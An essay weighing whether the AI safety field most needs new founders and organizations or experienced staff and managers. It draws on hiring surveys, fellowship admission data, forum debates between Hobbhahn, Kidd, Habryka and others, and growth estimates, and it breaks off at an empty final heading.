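# Does AI Safety Need More Founders and New Organizations, or More Staff?

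## What is said to be scarce: staff, jobs or organizations

The AI safety field consists of people and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through research, policy or support work. It is small, with roughly 1,100 full-time jobs in September 2025, spread over nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and teams inside AI companies. Philanthropists pay for much of the work, and the largest of them is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and they argue about the field's needs largely on that movement's online forum.

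Someone who wants to work in AI safety can take a job, keep applying for one, or start a new organization. Which of these does the most good depends on the field's bottleneck, meaning the resource that would add most to the field's output if it had one more unit. If skilled staff are the bottleneck, people who can do the work do the most good by joining an existing organization. If jobs are the bottleneck, one more applicant adds very little, because somebody nearly as good would have filled the job anyway, while a founder who creates five jobs adds a good deal. People in the field disagree about which is the bottleneck, partly because the phrase they use most often, "talent-constrained", fits several different situations.

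### Applicants, posts and supervisors

The usual example, given in the EA Forum's reference page *Talent vs. funding constraints*, compares two imaginary organizations with ten staff each. Organization A is short of talent, because it has $5 million a year but has been trying to hire for a year and has found nobody suitable. Organization B is short of money. It has under $1 million, just enough to cover its costs, and cannot afford to hire the several good people who have written to it.

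A third organization might have A's money and B's applicants, but only two senior researchers, who already supervise as many people as they can. Neither more money nor more applicants would help it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours noted in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* that several organizations it had surveyed in 2018 felt short of neither money nor talent, and suggested that management capacity and the burden of coordination were among the likely reasons. So at least three numbers should be kept separate: how many people apply, how many posts exist, and how many people can supervise whoever fills them. The number of supervisors largely determines the field's absorptive capacity, which is the number of additional people its organizations can usefully employ.

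A field can turn away hundreds of applicants and still have empty posts. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring across the field, Weronika Zurek reports that many openings for generalists (people employed to run programs, operations, hiring or strategy rather than to do research) draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. One organization recently received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. 80,000 Hours concluded in 2018 that posts are harder to fill when employers need a narrower profile, so a "talent gap" may be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute.

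A new organization creates jobs, but it also needs a leader and, before long, people to supervise its staff. If the field lacks supervisors, founding an organization adds jobs but makes that shortage worse.

### What a hire was worth

Talk of talent gaps goes back to Benjamin Todd, who argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that EA had focused on money when most of its causes had a greater shortage of people. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. This definition doesn't depend on how many people are applying.

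AI safety research was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for it, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other wealthy funders who held back because they saw too few able researchers. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to acquire.

Surveys seemed to support him. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people, most of whom responded at a gathering of EA leaders in Oakland, California; another 18 did not respond. Respondents came from across EA, including charity evaluators and animal welfare groups, with a minority from AI organizations. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organizations' talent constraints at 2.8 and funding constraints at 1.5. They also estimated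 how much money they would need today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years.

| | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

80,000 Hours described these answers as very similar to the previous year's, although the senior median had tripled. Nine of the 27 people who put a value on a senior hire gave a figure of $10 million or more. The junior roles included research assistant, events organizer and web developer. A job seeker could easily infer that an employer who would forgo $450,000 to keep a research assistant must be desperate for research assistants.

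80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives several reasons why that inference fails. Respondents seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. An organization that raises money easily will name a high price simply because extra money is of little use to it. The question was also about people the employer had already found, tested and trained, whereas a new applicant has yet to go through any of that.

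The most instructive reason is the cost of supervision, which affects how many applicants are worth hiring. In an invented example from 80,000 Hours, every hire takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year, and three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the organization. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much, and the third is not worth hiring despite producing two thirds as much as the best. If supervision cost half as much, the three would be worth $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000, and all of them should get an offer.

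There were also very few jobs. 80,000 Hours estimated that these roughly twenty organizations together had 20 to 40 openings a year, and that under 10% of applications succeeded. EA leaders again rated talent as the tighter constraint in a similar survey in 2019, but by then 80,000 Hours had added notes to its earlier articles, advising readers to think about specific skills instead.

The 2018 survey is more useful on specific skills. Respondents could pick up to six kinds of talent they would need more of over the next five years. For their own organizations, 20 picked operations, 20 picked management, 19 picked generalist research and 9 picked the skills of founders and entrepreneurs. For EA as a whole, founders' skills got 14 votes, compared with 23 for policy expertise and 21 for operations. Most respondents ran or worked in existing organizations, so they would probably notice a missing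 operations manager sooner than an organization that nobody had started.

### The applicants' side

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an anonymous EA Forum post from early 2019, describes these hiring rounds from an applicant's side. The writer had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students, had eight peer-reviewed publications, and had applied for 20 positions in twelve months without receiving an offer. Applying to one research program took 50 hours, a grant application took 40, and two job applications that reached a work trial took 32 each. All 20 applications together took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the writer guessed that searching for openings and sorting out visas would double that. Employers paid for some of the time in four of the 20 cases.

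The results were slightly better than the "20 rejections" people sometimes describe. The author withdrew from three of the processes, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never answered an unsolicited application. Only a few of the posts were related to AI. Still, the author knew several people with comparable records who had each applied for at least five positions without getting one.

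One commenter on the post had logged about 101 hours on specific applications in 2018. After spending 30 hours, the commenter won a place on the same research program that the post's author had spent 50 hours applying to. The commenter attributed this partly to having more than $10,000 in savings and parents to move back in with, and thought the field was losing people who had neither.

Accounts from 2026 are similar, but concern AI safety directly. A freelance web designer who decided in late 2025 to move into the field took careers advice, enrolled in courses, went to conferences and volunteered to redesign websites for two AI safety organizations. Six months later, the designer had promising leads but no confirmed paid work. A senior professional from another industry applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial and two work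 tests totalling eight hours.

Employers may be wasting good people, but rejected applicants are poorly placed to know, and employers report different things. One hiring manager routinely sees at least 20 candidates in a round who look ready to advance. Another organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly once they tried the work. The applicants' stories do show that applying is a burden, and most applicants get nothing for it.

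### The pipeline in 2026

Since 2019 the field has built a large training system, made up mainly of fellowships in which newcomers do supervised research for several months. The best known is MATS. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many still leave places unfilled.

Her review is the best single overview of the subject, and she is open about its weaknesses. In late April 2026 she gathered every post and document she could find from roughly the past three years. She also interviewed five senior operations professionals and talked with others in the field. She had been around AI safety for about four months at the time. Much of the published material comes from a few sources, especially MATS and the staff of Coefficient Giving, so their views of the field strongly influence hers. The fellowship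 figures come from her own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared.

Competition has grown quickly at MATS, which admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave these figures in a discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

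A falling admission rate is weaker evidence of wasted talent than it looks, because it counts applications, and the same people apply to many programs. Somebody who applies to ten fellowships that each take 3% of applicants has about a one in four chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. The rate also doesn't show how good the rejected applicants were, and it is consistent with two different accounts. Kidd said that MATS's measures of technical ability, such as mentors' ratings and coding scores, had risen as the rate fell. A critic in the same discussion replied that a prestigious program would attract more and more people who only wanted the prestige, so he would expect the rate to fall if selecting well were getting harder.

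It is harder to establish what happens to fellows afterwards. Zurek cites MATS's report that 80% of alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organizations in the field. That is a good record, but it is self-reported, and MATS can choose among far more applicants than most programs. The 80% also doesn't measure the program's effect, because some of these alumni would have found safety jobs without MATS, as some rejected applicants did. The 10% doesn't show how many of the organizations lasted or did useful work. Zurek thinks the share who stay in the field is probably lower across fellowships as a whole, particularly after short or remote programs.

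Simple arithmetic supports her view. The figure of 1,100 jobs comes from a list of organizations and estimates of their relevant staff, about 620 in technical work and 490 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. If 80% of 2026's fellows took jobs in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people within about a year, more than it employed in total in 2025. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. From a base of 620, that would add about 130 jobs in a year, plus any vacancies left by departing staff.

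Those numbers cannot all measure the same thing. The headcount is surely too low, since it misses many academics and Chinese institutes and counts just 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, though it also overcounts some institutes with broader interests. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates safety staffing at the AI companies and concludes that everyone might fit on one transatlantic flight, so the companies probably don't have thousands of uncounted safety jobs. The total of 2,000 to 2,500 may count some people more than once, because some take two or three fellowships in a row. Even after generous corrections to both figures, the programs appear to be training newcomers considerably faster than employers are creating jobs for them.

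It is a separate question whether those newcomers could fill the vacant posts, or whether enough of them could start organizations. Zurek found no reliable headcount for 2026 and almost no public information on hiring needs in policy organizations. She also knew of no incubator (a program that helps people find co-founders, advice and first funding) that had published evidence of a shortage of promising founders.

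## The argument for more founders and organizations, and its critics

### Marius Hobbhahn's argument

In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued on the EA Forum that AI safety needed many more organizations. He had recently started one, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he warned readers that this made him biased. He granted that it is normally wiser to join an existing organization, find mentors there and help it grow. But he thought AI safety was an exception, because so many capable people could not find positions in the field.

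Apollo was in the middle of a hiring round, and Hobbhahn thought that its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. Across the field, he guessed that about twice as many people as there were positions could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and about 20 times as many could do so within six months if somebody mentored them well. He had no formal method and based these guesses on Apollo's applications, on people he had seen training programs and AI companies reject, and on conversations with others who were hiring. He didn't think rejected applicants could simply do research on their own with a grant, since few people with families or established careers would accept the insecurity.

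His second premise was that existing organizations would not grow fast enough to employ these people. If making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo program (400,000), a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but he preferred tenfold growth every two years, which he thought would probably require new organizations.

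The third premise was that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety, and some might have worked on making AI more powerful. They would leave with useful skills and could apply elsewhere. Hobbhahn therefore wanted funders to back groups of up to five people with a reasonable plan, even fairly junior ones, for about a year at $100,000 to $300,000 per person.

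Hobbhahn expected several objections. One was that the field lacks good research agendas, and people able to lead them, more than it lacks organizations. He replied that people can learn to lead research, and that a new group can spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work while it develops its own ideas. Another objection was that mentors are the bottleneck. He answered that every mentor was once a beginner, that more organizations would give more people the chance to practice, and that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers.

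Others worried that a safety organization might speed up dangerous AI. Hobbhahn took this seriously, but thought a group with less than about $50 million couldn't train models near the frontier. Funders could also choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and the groups could be careful about what they published.

### Is failure really cheap?

Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which is weaker than it first appears. People who could contribute within a month only narrowly miss being hired, so they are also the most likely to get the next job that opens. People who need half a year of mentoring have fewer alternatives, but the people who would mentor them have many. If an experienced researcher starts a group with four newcomers and it closes after a year, the field may have lost almost nothing from the newcomers' time, but the researcher could have spent that year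 leading a team somewhere else. Hobbhahn's premise therefore applies much better to a failed organization's staff than to its founder.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 training programs and found that none had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants, or any other comparison group. All of the programs score applicants and keep their contact details, so a follow-up would be fairly cheap. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, proposes comparing people just above and just below the cutoff eighteen months after the decision, and pooling several programs because each cohort is small. Hobbhahn was writing about the applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff. If most of them were working in AI safety anyway, his third premise would be doubtful.

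The available evidence is suggestive and mixed. In a MATS alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this to suggest that many participants were keen enough to have entered the field regardless. One machine-learning engineer commented under Hobbhahn's post that many safety organizations had rejected him and that he was tired of working alone on a small grant. He later added that the post had led him to a good job. He had been contributing before he got the job, though probably less than he could have.

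On the other side, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who did best had started out with ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". This supports Hobbhahn's argument that if nobody can pick out the best researchers in advance, it makes sense to give more people a chance. He was replying to people who say that only the very best researchers matter and that they already get jobs.

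Some of the unused talent may also have found work since 2023. Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS participants to get jobs immediately after the program, and wrote that the field was nowhere near that. The 80% that MATS now reports for its earlier alumni has no such time limit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but people who get into MATS seem to have much less trouble finding work than he described. If a large pool of wasted talent remains, it is probably mostly people whom the best programs turn away.

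### Ryan Kidd's case for founders

Two years after Hobbhahn, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field fails to attract and support the founders who would create its jobs. Kidd has a stake in the question too, since he heads an organization that trains newcomers. He described the post as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

His main reason is that a good founder or field-builder (someone who recruits, trains or connects people in the field) enables many others to work, while an ordinary hire adds only one person's work. Yet researchers tend to get more status, higher pay and better access to shared offices and advisers, so a talented person who could do either has good reason to choose research. Kidd also suspects that the people most worried about AI catastrophe are disproportionately cautious and theoretical, unlike the typical company founder.

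Kidd also blames funders. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations, and an influential 2022 memo warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. He wants funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organizations, and career advisers and podcasts to give founders more attention. He later added grantmakers to his list of what limits growth, alongside strong founders and field-builders.

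Zurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, agrees that the field rewards research more than leadership. She also says that incubators and funders look for founders with credibility, which people usually gain through research fellowships, and that those fellowships turn away most people whose strengths lie outside research. However, she relies heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, so her agreement is not fully independent support. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, replied to Kidd that founding an organization is already fairly high status, at least once the organization seems to have momentum.

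### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd writes about making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He says that applications from would-be MATS mentors grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25 a year over the same period. A later version of his post gives a factor of 2.2 for mentor applications. The field's estimated headcount and the 21% annual growth in its technical staff come from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The table converts these goals and measurements into yearly rates.

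| | Growth per year | After two years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace (tenfold in two years) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| Hobbhahn's slower pace (tenfold in four years) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Kidd's upper goal (100-fold in eight years) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Kidd's lower goal (tenfold in eight years) | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
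| Researchers at work, according to Kidd | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 6 times |
| Technical staff, according to McAleese | 1.21 times | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |

To meet Kidd's lower goal, the field would have to grow by 33% a year instead of 25%, which somewhat faster hiring might achieve. Only his upper goal requires a different kind of expansion, and it matches the pace Hobbhahn thought existing organizations could manage. Actual growth has fallen well short of Hobbhahn's preferred pace. From his starting range of 100 to 500 people, that pace would have produced 1,000 to 5,000 by September 2025, when McAleese counted about 620 technical staff.

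The growth figures also don't show that the field lacks founders. A shortage of money or supervisors could just as easily make applications grow faster than jobs. Kidd and McAleese are also not fully independent sources, since Kidd shared data with McAleese.

### Could existing organizations do the growing?

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that large organizations normally add more people than small ones, because a company's percentage growth doesn't depend much on its size. If every organization grows by 10%, one with 200 people hires 20 and one with ten hires one. The commenter also suspected that most people able to found an organization could be senior managers instead, and would do more good that way. Hobbhahn answered that existing organizations were hiring too slowly to give such a person a team quickly, and that someone with a new research agenda might have nowhere to pursue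 it.

Magdalena Wache, another commenter, used to think that expanding existing organizations was more efficient. After talking to a few people who worked in them, she concluded that expansion was harder than she had assumed, because management gets more difficult, overheads fall less than one would expect, and a large group takes longer to change direction. Its projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the rest. Her reasons are sensible, but they rest on a few conversations, and a new organization will run into the same problems if it succeeds.

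Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, made the point about size more bluntly in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argued that if Kidd only wanted a bigger field, Kidd should send people to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR AI, which could absorb many of them. Habryka thought the results would often be bad, but he didn't see how Kidd's argument ruled this out. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organization or training program, but he gave little reason.

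McAleese's list offers a rough check. It contains 20 technical groups founded in 2024 or the first nine months of 2025, including one university lab and a team inside Meta. Together they had about 107 staff, 44 of them at Goodfire and Transluce, and the median group had three people. The groups founded in 2023, which had had longer to grow, averaged about ten staff, excluding the UK government's AI Security Institute. Apollo, one of these older groups, had 19. If new organizations each grew to ten people in about two years, it would take 100 of them to employ 1,000 newcomers. The true average is probably lower than ten, because a list compiled in 2025 is likely to miss groups that had already closed.

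The same list can't show how fast older organizations hire. It gives one headcount for each organization, and McAleese appears to have applied that number to every year since the organization was founded. If so, his 21% mostly reflects when organizations started. Determining whether existing or new employers create more jobs would require yearly headcounts, which nobody in this debate has produced.

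### Selection and quality

Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution, because funders and advanced programs can keep their standards high even if growth brings in weaker candidates. Habryka objected that selection is harder than this assumes. He argued that people who feel entitled to a place keep trying after a rejection and learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for. Some will also try to weaken the selectors' judgment, and every test then becomes less informative. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants.

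Habryka was astonished by this because he thought the quality of the typical MATS participant had been falling for several cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was wrong and cited MATS's rising technical scores. But he agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about doing machine-learning research and less about strategy, which he considered an advantage.

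In the same discussion, someone who had participated in both the fourth and eighth MATS programs said that the quality of participants had gone down slightly. In their account, the later group had fewer people who stood out, but also fewer who were very incompetent. Some later participants had hardly thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested that quality fell because the first cohorts had drawn on a limited pool of people who had been interested in AI safety for years.

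So participants may well have become better at machine learning while fewer of them had thought hard about what the field should do. This matters especially for founding, because a program can train hundreds of good experimenters but few people who can decide what a new organization should work on. Another critic of Kidd's post pointed out that fast growth also leaves newcomers with fewer experienced people to learn this from.

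### Who is able to found one

Habryka, like Kidd, wants more people to found organizations, but he disagrees about who should. A normal company learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but a safety nonprofit gets feedback mostly from funders, AI companies and its own social circle. Its founder therefore needs an independent understanding of the problem, which Habryka thinks people develop and demonstrate by writing in public or by working closely with someone who has it. He expects many new founders without that understanding to drift into selling things to AI companies.

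Nanda was similarly cautious because founders constantly make hard judgments without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He expected most new groups in his own specialty to fail, and he couldn't easily think of a successful organization without a very experienced co-founder. Someone suggested Apollo as a counterexample. Kidd answered that its chief operating officer was highly experienced, but another commenter could find no earlier AI safety work on that officer's résumé.

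Kidd responded that people learn founding by doing it. He had recruited Nanda as a mentor when Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience, and that had worked out extremely well. But first-time founders usually lack the kind of program that surrounds a first-time mentor at MATS. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organizations, and defended learning on the job mainly for training programs, advocacy and products. This concession makes his proposal more plausible but narrower, because existing organizations badly want to hire the strong researchers he has in mind.

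Critics of the multiplier effect argue that a founder can multiply mistakes too. One commenter helped recruit people at AI safety workshops from 2018 to 2020, and the participant he most clearly influenced quit a job a few months later to help OpenAI build more powerful AI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies, so such cases seem rare among them. But another 22% work on safety at for-profit companies, and people who think that work mostly improves the companies' image would count many of them as failures too.

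Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Every post she found relied on anecdotes or on reasoning from vague information. She guesses that people start a few dozen organizations a year at most and that perhaps just a few turn out to be effective, but she has no data on how many survive. McAleese's lists fit the first guess, with 26 technical and non-technical entries for 2024. Zurek suspects that the field could use more founders, though she thinks there might already be enough and too little infrastructure to support them. Incubators could help settle this by publishing how many good applicants they turn away and how many places they leave empty.

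### Shorter timelines

When Hobbhahn wrote, a prominent public forecast put the arrival of transformative AI around 2040, though he preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

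The authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Few people starting an organization now can safely assume they have until 2033.

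This makes growth more urgent, since research that arrives after the critical period is worth much less. If the field grew 1.25 times a year, it would be only a quarter larger at the end of 2027 than at the start, and Kidd's eight-year plan would have barely begun.

But founding is a slow way to grow. Hobbhahn suggested that a new group spend half a year finding out whether its members work well together, then a year or so on other people's ideas before developing its own agenda. A group that followed this advice from January 2027 would be ready to develop its own agenda around the middle of 2028. If timelines are short, a failed organization is also a greater loss, because its staff have less time to use the skills they acquired and the year its founder spent is a larger share of the time left. For most people, short timelines are therefore a reason to join a team that already works well.

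The exceptions are founders who can be useful within months, because they know the field, have colleagues ready to join and have spotted work that no existing organization will do. If governments or companies slowed AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge, the case for founding early would also be stronger, because new organizations would have time to mature.

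## The argument for experienced staff in existing organizations

Teams that already work well mostly want experienced people. Newcomers are plentiful, but each needs someone to help choose a sensible problem, notice when the work is stuck and check the results. A senior researcher with time for this makes several junior posts possible. So does a research manager, who plans and supervises other people's research without necessarily supplying the ideas, or a chief operating officer, who builds the hiring and management systems a growing organization needs. People who stress the shortage of experienced staff conclude that anyone able to do one of these jobs should usually join an organization that already has money and applicants.

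### What one manager can add

A hypothetical team has two senior researchers, who can each spend 12 hours a week on supervision. Every junior researcher needs four hours of supervision a week: two on scientific questions, and two on planning, feedback on drafts and other obstacles to the work. The team can therefore take six juniors. It then hires a research manager who has 24 hours a week for the planning and feedback. Each junior now needs only two hours from a senior researcher, so the team can take 12. Hiring the manager makes room for six more juniors, whereas hiring a third senior researcher would have made room for three. If the team had hired a seventh junior instead, nobody would have had time to supervise them.

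However, a second manager would add nothing unless they could also answer scientific questions, because the senior researchers have no hours left. If the team could afford only eight juniors, the first manager would have opened two posts instead of six.

Research managers don't have to be great researchers, as Zurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so some people who plan to do research could achieve more by managing it. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026), a guide to senior management and operations careers, adds that managers need some knowledge of the research they oversee, but less than the researchers have. Much of the job is understanding people. One research manager at MATS describes having 30 minutes to find out how someone is doing, including what they are thinking but not saying.

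Vacancies in operations can hold up research too. Zurek thinks a good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 to about 80 staff within a year. If its researchers have to recruit the 40 or so new people, find managers for them and set their pay, they will have much less time for research.

### What employers report

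The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organizations based on its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews concerned technical work. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a given view.

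Interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even if there is money for more. Organizations therefore look for people who need very little supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. Fellowships help because they give employers months to watch someone work, but some interviewees found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

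This shortage can perpetuate itself. Hobbhahn was right that every mentor was once a beginner, but organizations with no time to train beginners will not produce many mentors. However, some large organizations clearly had the capacity to take more people, and internal headcount limits stopped them.

Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for juniors. Experienced engineers notice when AI has produced badly designed code and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and build tangled software that somebody later has to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. If they are right, training a newcomer for a year is less worthwhile than it was, since AI may be able to do the work by the time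 the newcomer has learned it.

That was a forecast. In late 2025, technical employers still strongly preferred what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments within an established agenda, but most expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. In the discussion below the report, MATS added that most organizations are founded by one Connector with a new agenda. So AI may make both good founders and senior researchers more valuable, and many of them will be the same people.

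MATS had also asked about hiring needs in 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). Groups with fewer than 10 staff wanted Iterators with some experience, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritized Amplifiers, MATS's name for strong managers and communicators. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that attracting Amplifiers was the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

80,000 Hours reports that senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior program manager, were the hardest to fill in two recent surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. The text of the review doesn't name the grantmaker or give either sample size. 80,000 Hours' own survey is probably the one that Barnes (2025) reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, for which Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people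 running organizations in the field.

Great chiefs of staff were hard to find, but so were people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several respondents thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready for posts outside technical research after a short course or fellowship. Barnes concluded that nobody needs ten years of experience to contribute. This suggests that the shortage is partly of particular skills, and that years of experience matter less than the word "senior" implies.

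BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports conversations with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers had most trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. In an earlier survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of effective altruism leaders, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit. Zurek, who cites the survey without giving its sample size, is unsure how far this finding applied to AI safety.

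Excluding the surveys of unknown size, this evidence consists of about a hundred interviews and responses, many probably from the same organizations. It is good evidence that employers struggle to fill these posts, but weaker evidence for the multiplier, because none of these studies measured how many more people an organization took on after hiring a manager.

### Generalists without a way in

Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers to AI safety, argued in 2026 that generalists lack a reliable route into the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), they estimate that about 2,000 people will train as research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 in programs for other kinds of work. A research fellowship gives newcomers contacts, knowledge of the field and a way to show they care about its goals. These programs select for research skills,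 so Zurek thinks personal connections are a generalist's most promising way in.

One round of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when the institute tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied. Kairos has a similar problem with its fellowship that prepares people to build university AI safety groups. Most participants have gone on to pursue research, although their experience would suit them to field-building.

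Organizations can usually hire outsiders for what Zurek calls "hard" operations, such as finance and law, but "soft" operations, such as managing programs or talent, require a good understanding of AI safety. For senior posts, organizations want both professional experience and commitment to the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their goals.

The gap between 2,000 and 300 is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because the estimate doesn't include the number of generalist vacancies. The field had roughly 1,100 jobs in 2025, so 300 trained people a year isn't obviously too few. Short programs for generalists also produce mainly beginners, while the strongest complaints are about a shortage of senior staff. The programs will relieve that shortage only if their graduates can advance quickly.

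80,000 Hours reports that many organizations promote early-career staff into senior positions because they can't find experienced outsiders who understand how the organization thinks. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy.

### Do employers overlook experienced outsiders?

Many experienced managers work outside AI safety, so employers may be causing part of the shortage themselves. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, technology and health care.

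Five people on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, for instance by asking which events and programs candidates had attended. Three organizations had difficulty judging credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates didn't know which signals employers cared about. Some organizations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying.

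Crude assumptions about other professions make this worse. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety, but that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. She explained in the comments that such people exist, but that employers have no obvious place to find them. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that the environmental, labor and religious movements have decades of field-building experience and that many of their networks are on sites such as LinkedIn.

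The interviews probably make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about the same difficulties, which would have appealed especially to people who had struggled. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had since found work from those who were still looking.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons for employers' caution. Senior staff make decisions that depend on unusual beliefs, such as that there is a serious chance of human extinction within ten years. People work better in an organization whose mission they believe in. Small, busy teams have little time to teach newcomers what everyone else already knows. 80,000 Hours adds that the bar is usually lower for well-defined work, such as building HR or IT systems.

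These reasons are persuasive for a chief of staff who speaks for the director, but much less so for someone who runs events. They also don't justify using attendance at the right conferences as a test of judgment. Whether the shortage is real depends mainly on whether a capable outsider needs a few weeks or several years to learn the field. If a few weeks are enough, employers are wasting good managers by requiring that knowledge in advance. Short paid contracts would be a good way to find out, and several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organizations and applicants use them too little.

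Some of the people who can't get in are starting their own projects. Five of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had turned to independent projects, and three more were considering it. Some registered legal entities or launched consultancies. They have the management experience that young founders lack, but they may not yet have the independent understanding of AI risk that Habryka considers essential in a founder.

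### How 80,000 Hours' advice has changed

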